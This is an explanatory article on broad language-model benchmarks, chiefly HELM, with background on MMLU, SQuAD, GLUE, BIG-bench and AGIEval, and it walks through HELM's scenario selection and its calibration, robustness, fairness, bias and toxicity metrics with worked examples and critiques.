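# HELM, BIG-bench and AGIEval: how broad evaluation suites measure language models

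## What a language model benchmark is and how the three suites came about

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models with one another, to track progress and, often, to compare models with people. A narrow benchmark tests one skill, subject or kind of work, such as finding the answer to a question in an encyclopedia paragraph. A broad suite combines many tests to measure a wide range of abilities. HELM, BIG-bench and AGIEval are three such suites. Stanford University published HELM in 2022, several hundred researchers contributed to BIG-bench, which appeared the same year, and a Microsoft team published AGIEval in 2023.

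### From a prompt to a score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced HELM, describes a language model as "a box that takes in text and generates text". The input is called the prompt, and the output is called the completion. The model produces the completion one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To test a model with an exam question, the tester therefore has to turn the question into a prompt for the model to continue, and then turn the completion into a score.

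Liang and colleagues use an anatomy question as their running example, and it shows both steps. It comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and the task is to choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis, and D is correct. The prompt opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. A different question follows, about the pleura (the membrane around the lungs), with its options and the correct letter. The prompt then gives the homeostasis question with its four options and ends with "Answer:". The most likely continuation of this text is a single letter.

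In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper behind MMLU, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compare only the probabilities a model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D, and take the highest as its answer. Suppose a model gives D a probability of 0.40, A 0.25, B 0.20 and C 0.05, with the rest spread over other tokens. Its answer is D, which is correct, so it earns one point. If D had come second, however narrowly, the model would have earned nothing. Accuracy is the total points divided by the number of questions.

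For the same question, HELM instead has the model generate exactly one token, always the most probable one, and a program checks whether that token is the right letter. A model whose most probable first token is "The", as in "The answer is D", gets no credit. A third method, used in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), omits the letters. It attaches each option, such as the word "homeostasis" or "tolerance", to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

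In the sample results Liang and colleagues give for the anatomy test, accuracy is 0.571, or about 57 right answers in 100. Blind guessing among four options earns 25%, so the useful range starts at 25% rather than zero. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% on MMLU as a whole, about the same as a test-taker who knew the answers to a quarter of the questions and guessed at the rest.

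### Solved examples, and models that follow instructions

Few-shot prompting means placing a few solved examples before the question, and zero-shot prompting means giving none. Brown and colleagues compared both with fine-tuning, the usual method until then, in which researchers trained a model further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, while few-shot prompting leaves them unchanged because the examples are only part of the text the model continues. Brown and colleagues typically fitted 10 to 100 examples into a prompt, whereas MMLU and HELM usually use five.

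The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when given five solved examples and about 37.7% without them. Five examples can teach very little about a subject such as anatomy, so much of that gap probably comes from showing the model what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what form is expected.

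The difficulty comes from how developers train a raw model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user wants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gives an example. Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get an explanation of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model was guessing at the pattern of a web page. By the same logic, a raw model given the homeostasis question with no solved example before it might add a fifth option or go on to the next question in the quiz.

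OpenAI's remedy was further training on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. Hired contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, GPT-3 generated new answers, the second model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI described the training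 as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

This makes a raw model's low score hard to interpret, because the model may not know the answer or may know it but fail to give it in the expected form. A model that people prefer also doesn't always score higher. In Ouyang and colleagues' first attempts, the same training lowered results on several public benchmarks, and they recovered most of the loss only by mixing some of the original kind of training back in.

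By 2023 the solved examples mattered less. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) found in *AGIEval* that GPT-4 averaged 56.4% on their exams with no examples and 59.2% with a few. They suggest instruction training as a plausible cause of the small difference, but did not test this separately.

### What counts as a human score

A human baseline is the score of people on the same or similar questions, and it depends heavily on who those people are. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report that unspecialised workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk got 34.5% right. They also estimate that experts would get about 89.8%, based on the scores of real exam-takers at the 95th percentile and on educated guesses where no such scores existed. In 2020, GPT-3 got 43.9%, which was better than the workers but only about half the expert estimate.

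Even a carefully measured human baseline can mix mistakes with differences in wording. For SQuAD, the reading test described below, the human score of 86.8% comes from comparing one worker's answers with those of others. Some of the 13-point gap below 100% must come from people highlighting slightly different words for the same correct answer.

### From SQuAD to MMLU

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) created *SQuAD* because existing reading tests were either good but small, or large but semi-artificial, with questions that a program had made by blanking out words. They paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Scoring uses F1, which gives partial credit when the model's words overlap with the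 reference answer. The team's first model scored 51.0%, and within months another group reached about 70%.

SQuAD tested only one skill, so a system could do well on it and be useless at other tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote in *GLUE* that most language systems of the day were built for a single task and struggled with unfamiliar data. They averaged a system's scores on nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether two questions mean the same thing. Some tasks had very little training data (634 examples in one case, against 393,000 in another), so a model had to apply what it had learned elsewhere.

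By July 2019, about a year after GLUE came out, the best model scored 88.4 on it, above the 87.1 of non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks. They kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE and invited other researchers to propose more. They received about 30 proposals and rejected those that were too easy for a standard model or too hard for people without long training. They required that most college-educated English speakers be able to solve the questions, which excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge. They also measured human performance on every task.

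MMLU reversed that rule. By 2020 models had again come close to human scores on SuperGLUE. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that hardly any benchmark tested what models had learned from their training text, which included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. Students gathered 15,908 questions from free online sources, at levels from elementary school to professional licensing. Models were to answer from prompts alone, without fine-tuning. For a while the scores separated models again. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance, while the largest ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues limited the test to multiple choice because nobody had a standard way to score free text.

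### The three suites

Each of the three suites started from a different complaint about this line of tests. The BIG-bench collaborators objected that benchmarks were short-lived, because researchers tend to drop them once models reach human level. *Multimodal Deep Learning*, a survey from January 2023, describes their solution as a living benchmark to which anybody could submit a task, with reviewers judging submissions on ten criteria. Small tasks were welcome, so that experts could contribute without paying for thousands of labelled examples.

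HELM's makers built it because comparisons between language models were patchy. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of its core tests, and the original papers for two prominent models, Google's T5 and an Anthropic model, had no dataset in common. Most benchmarks also measured only accuracy. The project took 50 people a year, according to Stanford HAI's public announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022).

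Zhong and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks relied on artificial datasets and gave little information about the problems people actually face. They also criticized MMLU for being only in English and for not naming its sources. The second criticism is too harsh, since Hendrycks and colleagues mention sources including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination.

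HELM was designed to test all major models under the same conditions, measuring accuracy and other qualities. BIG-bench was meant to probe what language models could do and to extrapolate what later ones would be able to do. AGIEval was designed to measure models on the exams people take to enter universities and professions.

The BIG-bench figures below come from two later papers, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025). The HELM and AGIEval figures come from those suites' own papers.

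| | HELM | BIG-bench | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Stanford University | 450 authors from 132 institutions | Microsoft |
| Date | November 2022 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| Number of tests | 42 scenarios | 204 tasks | 20 tasks with 8,062 questions |
| Source of the questions | Mostly existing datasets, some new ones | Contributors, who wrote tasks or adapted earlier datasets | Official exams, partly through earlier datasets |
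| Basis of the score | Seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency | A metric for each task, usually accuracy | Accuracy, or an exact match for fill-in answers |
| Languages | English | English and others | Chinese and English |
| Human comparison | Mainly model against model; people grade some generated texts | Human experts | Average and top exam-takers |

The test counts are not comparable across the columns because the suites divide their tests differently. HELM defines a scenario as one use of a model, specified by a task, a type of text and a language, and it counts all 57 subjects of MMLU as a single scenario. AGIEval splits the Chinese college entrance exam alone into nine tasks.

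All three suites predate today's reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, and agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The suites' first results, for models such as GPT-3 and the original GPT-4, are out of date, but their designs are still in use. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the documentation of the HELM software, lists newer tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, although the project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* takes its data from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater when researchers picked them.

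## How HELM chooses what to test

For HELM, Liang and colleagues first described the range of uses a language model might have, then chose part of that range to test, so that readers could see what they had left out. GLUE and SuperGLUE, by contrast, consist of whatever tasks their makers gathered.

The unit of this description is the scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language. The type of text is further divided by what it is (news, fiction, social media), when people wrote it, and who wrote it or whom it is about. The paper's examples include answering questions about clinical notes that doctors write today in English, and detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt. HELM tests neither of these examples, which only illustrate how many scenarios are possible.

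In practice a scenario is a dataset, and the labels fit some datasets poorly. For example, the "who" label should describe a group of people, but a file of scenario labels on Stanford NLP's website gives it as "various online sources" for MMLU, which is where students found the questions.

### From 22 conference tracks to six tasks

Nobody has a complete list of the things people do with language, so Liang and colleagues started with the 22 tracks, or subject areas, of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing. They listed the standard tasks in each track, such as summarisation and sentence compression in the summarisation track. Five tracks, including the one on interpretability, yielded no tasks. They admit that deciding what counted as standard was partly subjective.

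From this list, they first removed tasks that don't suit a text-only English model, such as captioning images or translating, and then kept only those they judged to be user-facing. This second step excluded tasks that serve as steps inside other software, such as labelling parts of speech, and tasks with few applications of their own, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also left out dialogue because they were preparing a separate study of interactive uses. Five tasks remained, and they added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many unusual classification tasks that no track covers.

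The list of tasks started from what researchers studied, and filtering could only shorten it. Marketing copy is not among the conference tasks, although start-ups such as Jasper and Copy.ai were already using language models to write it by 2022. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) recall in *HELM Lite* that they released the original suite before ChatGPT came out. The core therefore lacks open-ended chat, which soon became the most familiar use of a language model.

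The six tasks became 16 core scenarios:

| Task | Core scenarios | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (two versions, with and without a supporting passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Answer questions from web searches, stories, conversations, exams and other sources |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (regular and TREC versions) | Rank web passages by how well they answer a search query |
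| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Summarise a news article |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Decide whether a comment on a news site is toxic |
| Miscellaneous text classification | RAFT | Sort texts for 11 practical purposes, such as spotting unfair terms of service |

Nine of the 16 scenarios test question answering, so any average that counts each scenario once gives that task more than half the weight. For variety within question answering, the team looked for questions from different sources and added tests of common sense, popular misconceptions and academic knowledge.

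For other tasks, the team often chose a dataset because of the extra material available for it. They picked IMDB for sentiment analysis because other researchers had already rewritten some of its reviews to reverse the verdict, which let the team check whether a model's answer changes too. It is the only dataset for that task because the team lacked the engineering time to add more. CivilComments has labels for the demographic groups that each comment mentions, so the team could compare a model's accuracy across groups. Their plan to measure seven qualities, which the next section covers, thus influenced which tests they chose as well as how they scored them.

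HELM had to adapt the information retrieval task because a language model cannot read nine million web passages for every query. A conventional search program first selects candidate passages. The model is then given each passage separately and asked whether it contains an answer to the query, for instance how much a spectacled bear weighs. The more probable the model's "Yes", the higher the passage ranks. Liang and colleagues call this method unorthodox and computationally intensive, and include it as a proof of concept.

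### Why HELM does not test every combination

Liang and colleagues chose to cover each task, genre and variety of English at least once, rather than test every combination. Datasets for many combinations did not exist, each scenario took engineering time and computing power, and they thought that more results would be harder to read. If a suite had to cover six tasks, five genres and four varieties of English, testing every combination would take 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 scenarios. Covering each at least once could take as few as six, because every scenario covers one task, one genre and one variety.

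This approach can miss a weakness that appears only in a particular combination. The paper's example is toxicity detection on text by marginalised groups. HELM tests toxicity detection on comments from news sites, and it covers African American English in a separate scenario, TwitterAAE, where the model only has to predict the text of tweets. The score is in bits per byte, and a lower score means better prediction. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, was the most accurate on this scenario, but it needed 2.114 bits per byte for African American English, about 40% more than the 1.506 it needed for White English.

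A moderator would want to know whether a model mistakes harmless African American English for abuse, but no HELM scenario tests this on text known to come from African American speakers. The closest substitute is a program that swaps words in the existing comments to imitate the dialect. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps miss more complex differences between groups.

The team also treated the three parts of a scenario unequally. They listed tasks systematically, but found types of text too complicated to list, so they looked for variety when choosing datasets instead. They tested only one of the world's 6,000 or more languages.

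### The 26 targeted scenarios

Beyond its core scenarios, HELM has 26 others in seven groups. Stanford CRFM's launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), presents them as a way to isolate specific skills and risks. Half of the 26 concern reasoning.

| Targeted evaluation | Scenarios | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | Predict text in several varieties of English; prefer an acceptable sentence to a faulty one |
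| Knowledge | 1, plus four from the core | Complete a fact, such as the capital of France |
| Reasoning | 13 | Solve logic puzzles, mathematics problems, programming exercises and legal questions; repair data tables |
| Memorisation and copyright | 2 | Continue a passage from a book or from software code |
| Disinformation | 2 | Write headlines for a given claim; write divisive posts |
| Bias | 1 | Answer questions in which a stereotype suggests an answer |
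| Toxicity | 2 | Continue the opening of a sentence, which may be harmless or offensive |

Some of these tests are designed so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. In one reasoning scenario, the prompt gives the model rules about an imaginary cow, including that a hot cow is purple. It then states that the cow is smart and hot, and the model has to conclude that it is purple. No training text could supply that answer, so the model has to apply the rule to get it right.

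LegalSupport, which the team built, is closer to real work. The model sees a legal argument and summaries of two court decisions, and must pick the decision that better supports the argument. The answers come from the signals that American judges, by convention, write before citing a case, such as "see" and "see also", where "see" marks the stronger support. The team could therefore extract thousands of questions from court opinions without paying lawyers to label them.

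The copyright test gives a model the opening of a passage from a book, or of a function from the Linux operating system, and measures how much of the original it reproduces. The team could afford only one completion per prompt, which would usually miss a passage that the model recites once in 20 attempts. The results therefore probably understate what a persistent user could extract.

Liang and colleagues kept the targeted scenarios separate from the core ones because the two groups serve different purposes. The core scenarios are meant to show how useful a model is in practice. They are called "core" because each is used to measure as many of the seven qualities as possible, not because they matter more. The targeted scenarios help explain the results and find risks that ordinary use rarely brings out. In the 2022 run, models seldom produced toxic text on the core scenarios, but all of them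 did so much more often when the prompt itself was toxic.

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences in models' factual knowledge. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had similar accuracy on most scenarios, but the larger one scored 34.3% on completing facts and the smaller one 22.3%. The larger model also led by about ten points on the version of NaturalQuestions without a supporting passage.

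### What standardisation changed, and what it cost

HELM raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had been tested from 17.9% to 96.0%. These figures cover 28 models and 16 scenarios, which make 448 pairings. Earlier work had tested about 80 of them, and HELM tested about 430. Technical problems prevented the remaining tests. Some models, for instance, did not provide the probabilities that certain scenarios require. HELM tested its other two models, which OpenAI had built for programming, only on reasoning.

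Liang and colleagues used a loose standard for the first percentage, counting any published result, even one from a later paper, whatever the test conditions. Many models had results on HellaSwag, for example, but researchers had fine-tuned Google's T5 for it and had only prompted GPT-3, so the two scores could not be compared fairly.

In another way the 17.9% exaggerates the problem, because HELM's makers chose the 16 scenarios themselves. Nobody had tested any of the models on some of them, and earlier coverage will always look poor when measured against unusual tests. Stronger evidence of disorder is that the team could find no public results for several models, including Yandex's YaLM.

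Identical conditions did not suit every model equally well, either. The team gave every model five solved examples, including T0++, a BigScience model whose developers had designed it to work without any. A later section on wording and scoring covers how much such choices matter.

The 2022 evaluation covered 30 models from 12 organisations. It took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario, with 17.4 million queries and about 12.2 billion tokens. The open models used about 19,500 hours on GPUs, the chips that run them, and the paper lists the fees for commercial models as $38,001. That total appears to be too low, because the paper's costs for each model add up to $43,230. Counting four identical entries of $1,743, for four Cohere models, only once gives the lower figure. Both totals use list prices, since the companies gave the team credits.

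Cost limited the testing as well. The team ranked scenarios by priority, could not test all of OpenAI's models as fully as planned, and used at most 1,000 questions per scenario. If a model gets half of 1,000 questions right, its score has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so small gaps between models on a single scenario mean little. Liang and colleagues warn that some of their comparisons may not be statistically significant. A year later, they called the original suite "quite heavyweight".

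### The listed gaps and the word "holistic"

The HELM paper has a section on what the suite leaves out. The missing tasks include writing marketing copy, stories and emails, as well as turning data into text, which was omitted by oversight, according to the paper. The missing types of text include medicine, finance, education and customer service, along with historical documents and text about events after a model's training. The paper calls for more attention to non-native speakers, to groups that matter outside the United States, such as castes in India, and to languages other than English. The targeted evaluations do not cover planning, spam, fraud or most kinds of privacy risk.

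HELM also leaves out Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla because the team had no access to them. The team did not explore fine-tuning, and it did not compare different ways of prompting across the whole suite.

Liang and colleagues treat this openness as part of what makes an evaluation holistic, together with broad coverage, several metrics and standard conditions. They argue that listing everything that could be tested makes it possible to see what wasn't. This worked for tasks. Turning data into text was on the original conference list, so the team could tell that their own filter had removed it. It works less well for types of text, because the team never listed them all. The missing types they name are only the ones they thought of, and there may be others.

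An explicit list lets readers check for mistakes, and this one contains some that understate what HELM tests. The paper says that HELM doesn't cover customer service or biomedical text anywhere. But in one part of RAFT, the model has to sort bank customers' questions, such as why a card payment failed, into 77 categories. Another part of RAFT deals with the side effects of drugs, and one language scenario includes medical research papers. The paper also says that HELM evaluates nothing by age or socioeconomic status, although HELM's bias test covers stereotypes about both.

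HELM's list of gaps helps readers avoid over-interpreting its scores, but it doesn't add to what the tests measure. A hospital choosing a model in 2022 could learn from the list that HELM was of little use to it, but not which model handled clinical notes best. That required new tests, some of which came later. The HELM documentation from Stanford CRFM includes leaderboards for medicine and finance, and Stanford CRFM published one for Arabic in December 2025, three years after the original suite. "Holistic" therefore describes HELM's ambition better than it describes the 2022 core, which covers six kinds of task in one language.

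## The seven qualities HELM measures

HELM scores models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. To choose these qualities, Liang and colleagues started with what researchers study, much as they had when choosing tasks. They took a public list of AI conferences, set aside those on computer vision and robotics, and noted which qualities of a system each research community cares about. This produced a list of 32 qualities, including accuracy, privacy, creativity, morality and emotional intelligence.

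They then kept only the qualities that a tester can measure from a model's outputs and their probabilities. This rule removed 25 entries. Nine, including privacy and training efficiency, require knowledge of how the developer made the model. Nine more, including accountability and user experience, depend on the society in which people use it. The remaining seven require a particular type of model, access to its internal workings, or knowledge of the larger system around it. However, the team added training cost and carbon emissions back because some developers publish the figures, and grouped both under efficiency.

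The list therefore covers qualities that outsiders could check in 2022, and those left out may still be important. Security, for example, is missing because it depends on the surrounding software. Liang and colleagues name user experience and the ability to trace a claim to its source among the missing qualities they most want measured.

Sixteen core scenarios and seven qualities make 112 pairs, and HELM covers 98 of them:

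| Quality | What HELM calculates | Better score | Core scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The usual score for the task | Higher | 16 |
| Calibration | The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy | Lower | 14 |
| Robustness | Accuracy when the model must also cope with typos and similar changes | Higher | 14 |
| Fairness | Accuracy when the model must also cope with changes of dialect, gender or name | Higher | 14 |
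| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions different groups | Lower | 12 |
| Toxicity | The share of outputs that a classifier flags as toxic | Lower | 12 |
| Efficiency | Time per request, and the energy and emissions of training | Lower | 16 |

Eight of the 14 empty pairs belong to HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU. In these four scenarios the model only chooses among given options, so it writes no text of its own to check for bias or toxicity. The other six belong to the two summarisation scenarios, which have no scores for calibration, robustness or fairness. HELM's calibration formula is meant for choices among possible answers. Liang and colleagues doubted that robustness and fairness results would be valid, because it is hard to specify how an ideal summary should change when the article changes.

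Some of the filled pairs provide very little information. In six of the 12 scenarios with bias and toxicity scores, the expected output is a label or a single word, such as "Positive" for a film review or "Yes" for a web passage, which leaves little room for biased or toxic language.

### Accuracy

HELM uses "accuracy" as an umbrella term for whatever score is standard for a task, averaged over all the questions. On multiple-choice tests the answer must match the correct one exactly. For labels such as "Positive", a looser match ignores capitals, punctuation and articles. Other tasks allow partial credit:

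- **F1**, for most free-text questions, combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Lake Geneva" and the model writes "near Lake Geneva", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.
- **Reciprocal rank**, for the regular MS MARCO search test, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. Third place earns 0.33, and anything below tenth place earns nothing.
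- **NDCG**, for the TREC version of that test, takes account of how relevant each passage is. It divides each passage's relevance grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If a model puts a passage of grade 1 above one of grade 3, the score is 2.89 / 3.63, or about 0.80.
- **ROUGE-2**, for summaries, measures how many pairs of adjacent words the model's summary shares with a human one.

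These scales are not comparable. The best model scored about 95.5% on film reviews, while the best ROUGE-2 score on XSUM, one of the two summarisation scenarios, was 17.9. Liang and colleagues thought the summaries were much better than their ROUGE scores suggested, and found that automatic scores mostly did not reflect the differences in quality they could see.

### Calibration

Calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be correct. To measure this, HELM sorts a model's answers by confidence, meaning the probability the model gave to the answer it chose, and divides them into ten bins of equal size. It then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

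Calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

For example, suppose a model's answers are split into two bins of 50. In the first, the model's confidence is 0.9 but only 70% of its answers are right. In the second, confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error in practice. With 1,000 questions, each bin holds 100 answers, and chance alone shifts a bin's accuracy by a few points, producing an error of roughly 0.03. Cohere's largest model came fairly close to that, with an error of 0.06 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories.

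Many other results from 2022 were far worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained model and the most accurate one tested, got 81.5% of HellaSwag right with a calibration error of 0.286. On CivilComments, where models judge whether comments are toxic, every model had an error of at least 0.40. Liang and colleagues also mention errors of about 0.5 for models from AI21 Labs, but these figures are unreliable. They explain elsewhere in the paper that AI21's service returned incorrect probabilities, so they left out its calibration results.

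A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, a model that guesses at random on two-option questions and gives each guess a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. HELM therefore also measures selective classification, in which a model may decline the questions it is least sure about. This matters when a person can answer those questions instead.

For this, HELM reports the accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model is most confident, and the average accuracy over every cut-off, from answering only the most confident question to answering them all. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets three right. If its mistake is the answer it was least confident about, the accuracies at the four cut-offs are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.94. If the mistake is its third most confident answer, they are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which average 0.85. Both measures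 use the model's probabilities only to rank its answers, so a model can do well even if all its probabilities are much too high.

### Robustness

A perturbation is a small change to a question, made to see whether the answer changes. For robustness, HELM makes four changes at once. It puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. The model's score on a question is its worst score over the original and the altered version:

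Robustness = (1 / number of questions) × Σ (lowest score on any version of the question)

When answers are either right or wrong, the model earns a robustness point only if it answers both the original question and the altered version correctly. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in their original form and 70 with typos added, but only 62 in both forms. Its robustness is 62%, even though the typos did not reduce the number of right answers. Robustness can therefore be lower than accuracy because the model answers inconsistently, as well as because it has trouble with messy text.

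In the HELM paper's toxicity detection test, Meta's OPT scored 50.8% for accuracy on comments that mention White people, but only 24.3% for robustness, which requires the model to be right on both the original comment and a version with altered spelling and spacing. On comments that mention Black people, it fell from 51.3% to 8.8%. Detecting toxicity is a two-way choice, so someone flipping a coin for each version would be right on both about 25% of the time. The robustness score for White people is about what guessing would produce, while the score for Black people is well below that, because the model lost about five in six of its correct answers when the spelling and spacing changed. Liang and colleagues rightly worry that moderation software might silence marginalised groups, but OPT was no better than chance for either group even on the original comments.

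Liang and colleagues describe typical drops of 5 to 10 points in question answering, but TNLG v2, the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, fell much further on NarrativeQA. Its score went from 72.6%, the third highest accuracy of any model, to 38.9% with the perturbations.

HELM adds typos to test whether a model keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same. It also uses contrast sets, such as rewritten IMDB reviews, to test whether the model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one. Among the core scenarios, only IMDB and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had contrast sets.

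The contrast sets exposed weaknesses that typos did not. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, lost only 1.7 points on film reviews with added typos, but fell from 95.6% to 86.9% when it also had to judge the edited reviews correctly. GPT-J, a small open model, scored 55% on BoolQ but only 3.6% when it also had to answer the edited questions correctly. A model that always gives the same answer can get about half of such a test right without ever getting both versions of a question right. Liang and colleagues conclude that automatic changes such as typos may understate how fragile models are.

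### Fairness

HELM calculates its main fairness score with the same formula as its robustness score, but changes the test inputs in different ways. A program replaces some words with African American English equivalents, swaps gendered words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", or exchanges names typical of one race or gender for those of another. Where necessary, it changes the reference answer to match. The program makes every replacement it can, which is unrealistic. Liang and colleagues expect the results to overstate the differences between groups, which they preferred to understating them.

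The resulting score mixes fairness with accuracy. Suppose model A answers 90% of the original questions correctly, and 80% correctly both before and after the names are changed. Model B scores 60% on both measures. Model A gets the higher fairness score, even though only model B is unaffected by the names. The score also doesn't show who is worse off, because failing on names typical of White people lowers it as much as failing on names typical of Black people.

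Where a dataset has group labels, as CivilComments does, HELM also compares accuracy between groups directly. The Anthropic model was right 61.0% of the time overall, 62.8% on comments mentioning Christians and 54.7% on comments mentioning Muslims. These figures are easier to interpret than the combined score, and they show which groups the model does better on. Most datasets have no such labels, however. HELM reports the group results separately because the right way to combine them depends on the use.

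### Bias

Fairness concerns how accurate a model is for different groups, while bias concerns what it writes about them. Liang and colleagues borrow a definition of social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" and measure it by counting words. They add up the words for each group in all of a model's output for a scenario, turn the counts into shares, and compare these with equal shares:

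Representation bias = ½ × Σ |observed share of group − equal share|

Their example has four sentences about mathematicians and a family playing football, with five male words, such as "his" and "father", and two female ones, "her" and "daughter". The shares are 5/7 and 2/7, so the bias is ½ × (|5/7 − 1/2| + |2/7 − 1/2|) = 0.214. A bias of 0 means perfect balance, and 0.5 means only one gender appears.

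A second measure, for stereotypes, restricts the counting to texts that contain a particular word, such as a profession. If the texts about mathematicians contain three male words and one female word, the score is ½ × (|3/4 − 1/2| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 0.25. HELM averages these scores over a long list of professions.

The formula gives the same result for five female and two male words as for the reverse, so the score doesn't show which gender dominates. It also doesn't measure what the text says about people, so a model that mentions women as often as men, but always with contempt, gets a perfect score. Equal shares are also a debatable target, since an accurate summary of an article about two brothers will contain mostly male words. Liang and colleagues suggest that future measures should correct for bias in the source text.

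The word lists cause further problems. Neither of the 20-word gender lists includes "wife", "husband" or "queen", so "his wife became queen" counts as one male word and no female ones. The list of professions includes "nun" and "businesswoman", for which an even mix of pronouns would be odd. For race, HELM counts surnames from White, Hispanic and Asian lists. It has no list for Black people, and its White list includes Jackson and Williams, which are common among Black Americans.

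A small number of names can also produce an extreme score. With three racial groups, the highest possible bias is 2/3, and a model reaches it if only one surname from the lists appears in its entire output. On NarrativeQA, all but three models scored exactly 0.667. Liang and colleagues note that models rarely used the listed names there, so the maximum score is almost no evidence of prejudice. They also admit that the validity of their bias measures is largely unverified.

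### Toxicity

Toxicity is an umbrella term in HELM for hate speech, violent speech and abuse. To detect it, the team used Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. HELM counts an output as toxic if the estimate is at least 0.5:

Toxicity = outputs with an estimate of 0.5 or more / all outputs

Liang and colleagues illustrate this with three completions. The classifier flags one of them, so the toxicity is 1/3. The flagged text, "son of an immigrant grocer", continues a sentence about the father of the American politician Caspar Weinberger. Most people would find nothing wrong with it, so the example also shows that a classifier can flag harmless text.

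False alarms matter most when real toxicity is rare, because a few wrong flags could change which model looks safest. Perspective API flagged under 1% of outputs as toxic on NaturalQuestions and QuAC, two other question-answering tests. On NarrativeQA, it flagged 2 to 3% of outputs from several models, but Liang and colleagues suspect that it may make more mistakes on stories.

The classifier can also miss toxic text. HELM gives it only the model's output, so a reply such as "Yes, all of them" looks harmless even if the question was hateful. The cut-off of 0.5 also means that a mildly rude sentence counts the same as a violent threat if both pass it. Liang and colleagues knew of many of the classifier's flaws and chose it partly because other researchers had documented them well. They thought a newer detector might be better, but its weaknesses would be harder to know. They published all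 the models' outputs, so others can repeat the count with a different classifier.

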